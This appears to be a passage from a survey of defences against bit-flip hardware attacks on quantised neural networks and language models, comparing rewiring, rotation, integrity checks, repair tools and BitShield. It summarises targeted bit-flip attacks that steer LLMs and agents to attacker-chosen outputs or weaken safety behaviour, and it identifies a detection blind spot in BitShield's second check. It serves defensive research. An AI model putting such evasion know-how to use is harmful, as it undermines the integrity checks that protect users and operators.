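Binarising a language model would mean repeating a very expensive training run, often without the original data. Even fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, takes a lot of computation for models this large and may make the model worse. Defenders have therefore looked for ways to modify a trained model's weights without further training.

Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024), in *Forget and Rewire*, make use of weights that contribute almost nothing. Their method is for transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image classifiers. It uses gradients to find the most and least sensitive weights in each linear layer, then reassigns the idle connections to share the work of the important ones. Suppose an output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$, where $w_2$ matters a great deal and $w_3$ hardly at all. A simple rewiring would be

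$$y \approx w_1x_1 + w_2\,\frac{x_2}{2} + w_2\,\frac{x_2}{2}$$

The third connection no longer carries $x_3$, so the output loses only the small term $w_3x_3$. The layer now multiplies each copy of $w_2$ by half of $x_2$, so an error in either copy does half the damage. Each copy's gradient is also half as large, so a search for sensitive bits ranks it lower.

With the defence, attackers needed 1.6 to 4 times as many flips to cut accuracy by more than 10%. Rewiring 15% of the parameters in each layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.97% and added up to 4.5% to inference time and 9.3% to storage. The defence needs no retraining and no clean reference copy, but the list of rewired connections has to stay intact. The protection is modest for models that a handful of flips can destroy, because even a fourfold increase would raise three flips to only 12.

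Liu and Chen's Rotated Robustness spreads the large activations much more widely. Their method relies on an orthogonal matrix $Q$, one that rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its overall length. Multiplying by $Q$ and then by its transpose $Q^\top$ changes nothing, so a layer with inputs $X$ and weights $W$ can be rewritten as

$$XW=(XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The defender computes $Q^\top W$ once, rounds the result to 8 bits again and stores it in place of the original weights. While the model runs, it applies $Q$ to the activations before each protected layer.

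The matrix is built from a step that mixes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. A 6 paired with a 0 becomes two values of about 4.2. Repeating the step $d$ times spreads one activation over $2^d$ positions and divides its size by $2^{d/2}$. After nine steps, the 6 in the OPT-125M example contributes about 0.27 to each of 512 positions. Other activations can add to these values, so Liu and Chen don't claim that every rotated value is small. To save time, they mix the largest activations most thoroughly and the others less.

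They ran progressive bit search on eight language models, recomputing gradients after every flip. Undefended models passed a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, OPT-125M reached that level at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, and the other six were still below it after 100 flips. QuaRot, a rotation designed only to make models easier to compress, protected five of the eight equally well. Some operators may therefore get much of this protection as a side effect of compression.

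Forget and Rewire did worse in the same test, with every model failing within 46 flips. But Liu and Chen set its rewiring ratio to 0.05%, far below the 15% in the original paper's main overhead figures, so this result is weak evidence of how the method performs at higher ratios.

They also considered an attacker with full knowledge of the rotation. Recreating the original one-bit failures would take 1,906 bit flips in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. These figures are for reproducing one particular error, and causing a different error may take fewer flips. In OPT-125M, the ordinary search had already passed the failure threshold with 79 flips, although the damage was milder.

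Rotated Robustness needs some trusted data, though no clean copy or separate checker. The trusted data are the order of the activations, how deeply to mix each one, and a list of signs. Liu and Chen assume that the attacker can't change any of these. They also restrict flips to the weights of linear layers, excluding word embeddings, normalisation layers and the scales that convert stored integers back to weights. One wrong scale can affect many calculations at once, as can the biases that CoarseHammer corrupts.

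### Checking billions of weights

Wang and colleagues' complaint about the overhead of integrity checking had little support in the figures for small classifiers, but it is more convincing for language models. Liu and Chen measured several defences on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, with eight requests at a time. The table gives the percentage overhead for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defence | Storage | Time to read the prompt | Time to generate a token |
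|---|---|---|---|
| Forget and Rewire | 1.4 | 434 | 118 |
| RADAR | 0.05 | 4.4 | 123 |
| QuaRot | 0.02 | 23 | 5.6 |
| Rotated Robustness | 0.10 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

RADAR's checksum adds little time while the model processes a prompt, because the processor uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once. When the model generates text, the processor uses each weight for only one new token per request, so checking all the weights more than doubles the time.

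RADAR would also need more protected memory at this size, about 3 megabytes for its signatures instead of a few kilobytes. The data for Rotated Robustness would take over 6 megabytes. Data this large is much harder to fit into memory the attacker can't reach.

Liu and Chen timed their own software versions of RADAR and Forget and Rewire. They warn against treating these times as reproductions of the original results, which came from smaller models on different hardware. A better implementation could be considerably faster.

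### Finding and repairing the damage

BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, is a tool that can repair a language model after an attack, with or without a clean copy of the model.

With a clean copy, the tool runs both models on the same inputs and compares their hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one block of layers to the next. The first block where they differ by more than rounding noise probably contains the fault. The tool then narrows the search to one part of that block, uses hashes to find altered weight arrays, and compares only those arrays weight by weight. For a model with 16 blocks, this took about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged array with the clean one restored full accuracy in every test.

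Reloading the whole model would be simpler, but Karamat and colleagues argue that moving that much data can be slow and that the saved copy may also be damaged. This mode still depends on a trusted reference, as integrity checking does.

Without a clean copy, the tool looks for a block whose influence is suspicious. Each block adds a correction $F_i(h_i)$ to the hidden state $h_i$ it receives. The tool multiplies that correction by a factor $\alpha$:

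$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\alpha F_i(h_i)$$

The tool tries eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4 for each block and adds up the resulting changes in loss on questions with known answers. For a damaged block, the loss rises sharply when $\alpha$ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. If a block's total stands out from the rest, the tool switches off that block's correction and tests the model again, in case another block is also damaged.

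Karamat and colleagues chose damaging bits with the method behind the three-flip attack, usually flipping one at a time. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell from 61% to 3.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 69% to 3.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the faulty block raised accuracy to 51% and 56%, respectively. That could keep a service running until someone reloads the model, but 10 to 13 points would be a large permanent loss. The operator also has to trust the repair program and the test questions.

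### When the attacker chooses the output

Forget and Rewire, Rotated Robustness and BitFlipScope report their main results for attacks that cause general failure. Nazari and colleagues describe an attacker who redirects one class and leaves the rest intact, but the flip counts they emphasise are for attacks that reduce accuracy. Liu and Chen call some of their attacks "targeted" because gradients guide the choice of bits. The second half of Wang and colleagues' claim, that hardening exposes a model to attackers who choose its output, appears untested for these defences on language models.

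*TFL* (2026) describes a targeted attack that makes a language model give outputs the attacker has chosen for selected prompts. It uses fewer than 50 bit flips and largely preserves the model's other abilities. Other attacks use bit flips to weaken a model's safety behaviour.

*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the threat to agents, which are language models that call other programs as tools. An attacker can then also influence which tools the model uses. The paper reports that no existing defence is designed for this case. To test a possible defence, the researchers assumed that the defender knew exactly which bits the attack would choose and blocked up to 100 of them. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model, so many other combinations of bits must also work.

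Rotation's effect on these attacks is hard to predict. An attacker who wants to change the answer to one prompt needs activations that are strong for that prompt and weak for others. Rotation mixes activations, which could make such selective changes harder. But a small, precise change may not depend on very large activations, in which case rotation would remove little that the attacker needs.

Without a clean copy of the model, BitFlipScope looks poorly suited to finding targeted attacks. It relies on changes in loss on ordinary questions, and a stealthy attacker chooses flips that keep that loss low. Comparing the model's hidden states with those of a clean copy might still work, because a flip can alter them slightly without changing the answer. Karamat and colleagues didn't test either method against targeted attacks.

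### Flips in the program code

A deep-learning compiler turns a network into a standalone program, with the instructions in one part of the file and the weights in another. Both sit in ordinary memory while the program runs, so Rowhammer can corrupt either.

*BITSHIELD*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, gives an example of the damage one wrong instruction can do. Two bytes, 89 and C3 in hexadecimal, make the processor copy a number. Flipping one bit turns 89 into C9, and the two bytes become separate instructions that end the current function and return to the code that called it, so the rest of the calculation never runs. If this happens in the last layer, the output may be all zeros, and the program gives the same answer for every picture.

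The researchers compiled 13 image classifiers and flipped every bit of the compiled code, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits reduced accuracy to random guessing when flipped. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet had 22,008 such bits among about 460,000, or roughly one in 21. By contrast, random flips in quantised weights rarely matter.

Weight hardening does not protect against these flips, because the weights remain correct. Chen and colleagues write that quantisation makes no notable difference either, but in their figures the number of dangerous bits fell by more than half in two of three networks, although each still had over 11,000.

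Checks on the weights fail because the checker is part of the same program as the model, and flipping a bit in its code can make the processor skip the comparison. Aegis can't be used instead, because the compilers Chen and colleagues considered don't support exits chosen while the program runs. ObfusBFA shifts the instructions to make dangerous code bits harder to hit, whereas BitShield tries to detect the flips.

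### How BitShield protects itself

BitShield adds two checks to the compiled program. The simpler one runs before every layer, computes a checksum of the program's code, and crashes the program if the result differs from the value recorded during compilation. An attacker might disable this check by flipping a bit, so the second check also depends on the correct checksum.

The second check needs certain numbers, $W$, for its calculation. The program combines them with the original checksum $c_0$ through XOR, the bit-by-bit comparison that HASHTAG also uses. It then applies the current checksum $c$:

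$$W\oplus c_0\oplus c$$

The two checksums cancel and leave $W$ if the code is intact, but usually leave a wrong number that corrupts the calculation if the code has changed. The attacker has no single yes-or-no comparison to skip at this point, and the compiler scatters the masking instructions throughout the layer.

The calculation measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to push the network's answer towards a blind guess. Before deployment, the defender runs all the training data through the program and records the smallest, average and largest values. The accepted range extends slightly beyond the smallest and largest, so if the three values were 6, 10 and 20, the default setting would accept anything from 4.8 to 23. A value outside the range raises an alarm, whether the cause is a changed weight or a changed instruction.

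BitShield needs a trustworthy compiler, sound training data, and something to compare the final value with the range, but it doesn't need retraining or a clean copy of the weights. Chen and colleagues leave the comparison to the user. If it runs as ordinary code outside the protected program, an attacker could flip a bit there and disable the second check. BitShield therefore moves much of the trust into the program it protects, but it still needs part of what Wang and colleagues call an extra trustworthy application.

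### What the BitShield tests measured

Chen and colleagues simulated memory with weak cells at rates reported for real modules. Their attackers knew the defence and could place the program anywhere in memory. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without being detected or causing a crash.

None of the 5,000 attacks on code succeeded. In 2,346 of them, the attacker couldn't find a suitable bit that would avoid the defence, and BitShield detected another 2,511. The remaining 143 did too little damage to succeed. Attacks on weights succeeded 7.5% of the time, down from 96% without protection, and the rate for individual models ranged from 1.2% to 24.8%. The paper's headline figure of 97.5% protection averages all three types of attack, two of which are attacks on code. BitShield added 2.47% to inference time on average and 8.22% at most.

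These results don't cover targeted attacks that preserve accuracy. About 80% of the dangerous code bits, when flipped, made the model assign most pictures to one class, but that failure is as easy to notice as any untargeted attack. Chen and colleagues left out T-BFA because they considered its attacker more constrained, although that attacker also has a different goal.

The second check may have a blind spot here. For a standard last layer with $C$ classes, its value works out as

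$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big|y_c-\frac{1}{C}\Big|\times\sum_j|h_j|$$

where $y_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ and the $h_j$ are the features entering the layer. The first factor depends on how confident the network is, but not on which class it chooses. TA-LBF alters only last-layer weights, so the features stay the same. If the network becomes as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one, the value hardly changes and the check raises no alarm. A backdoor trigger that produces unusually large features would be easier to catch.
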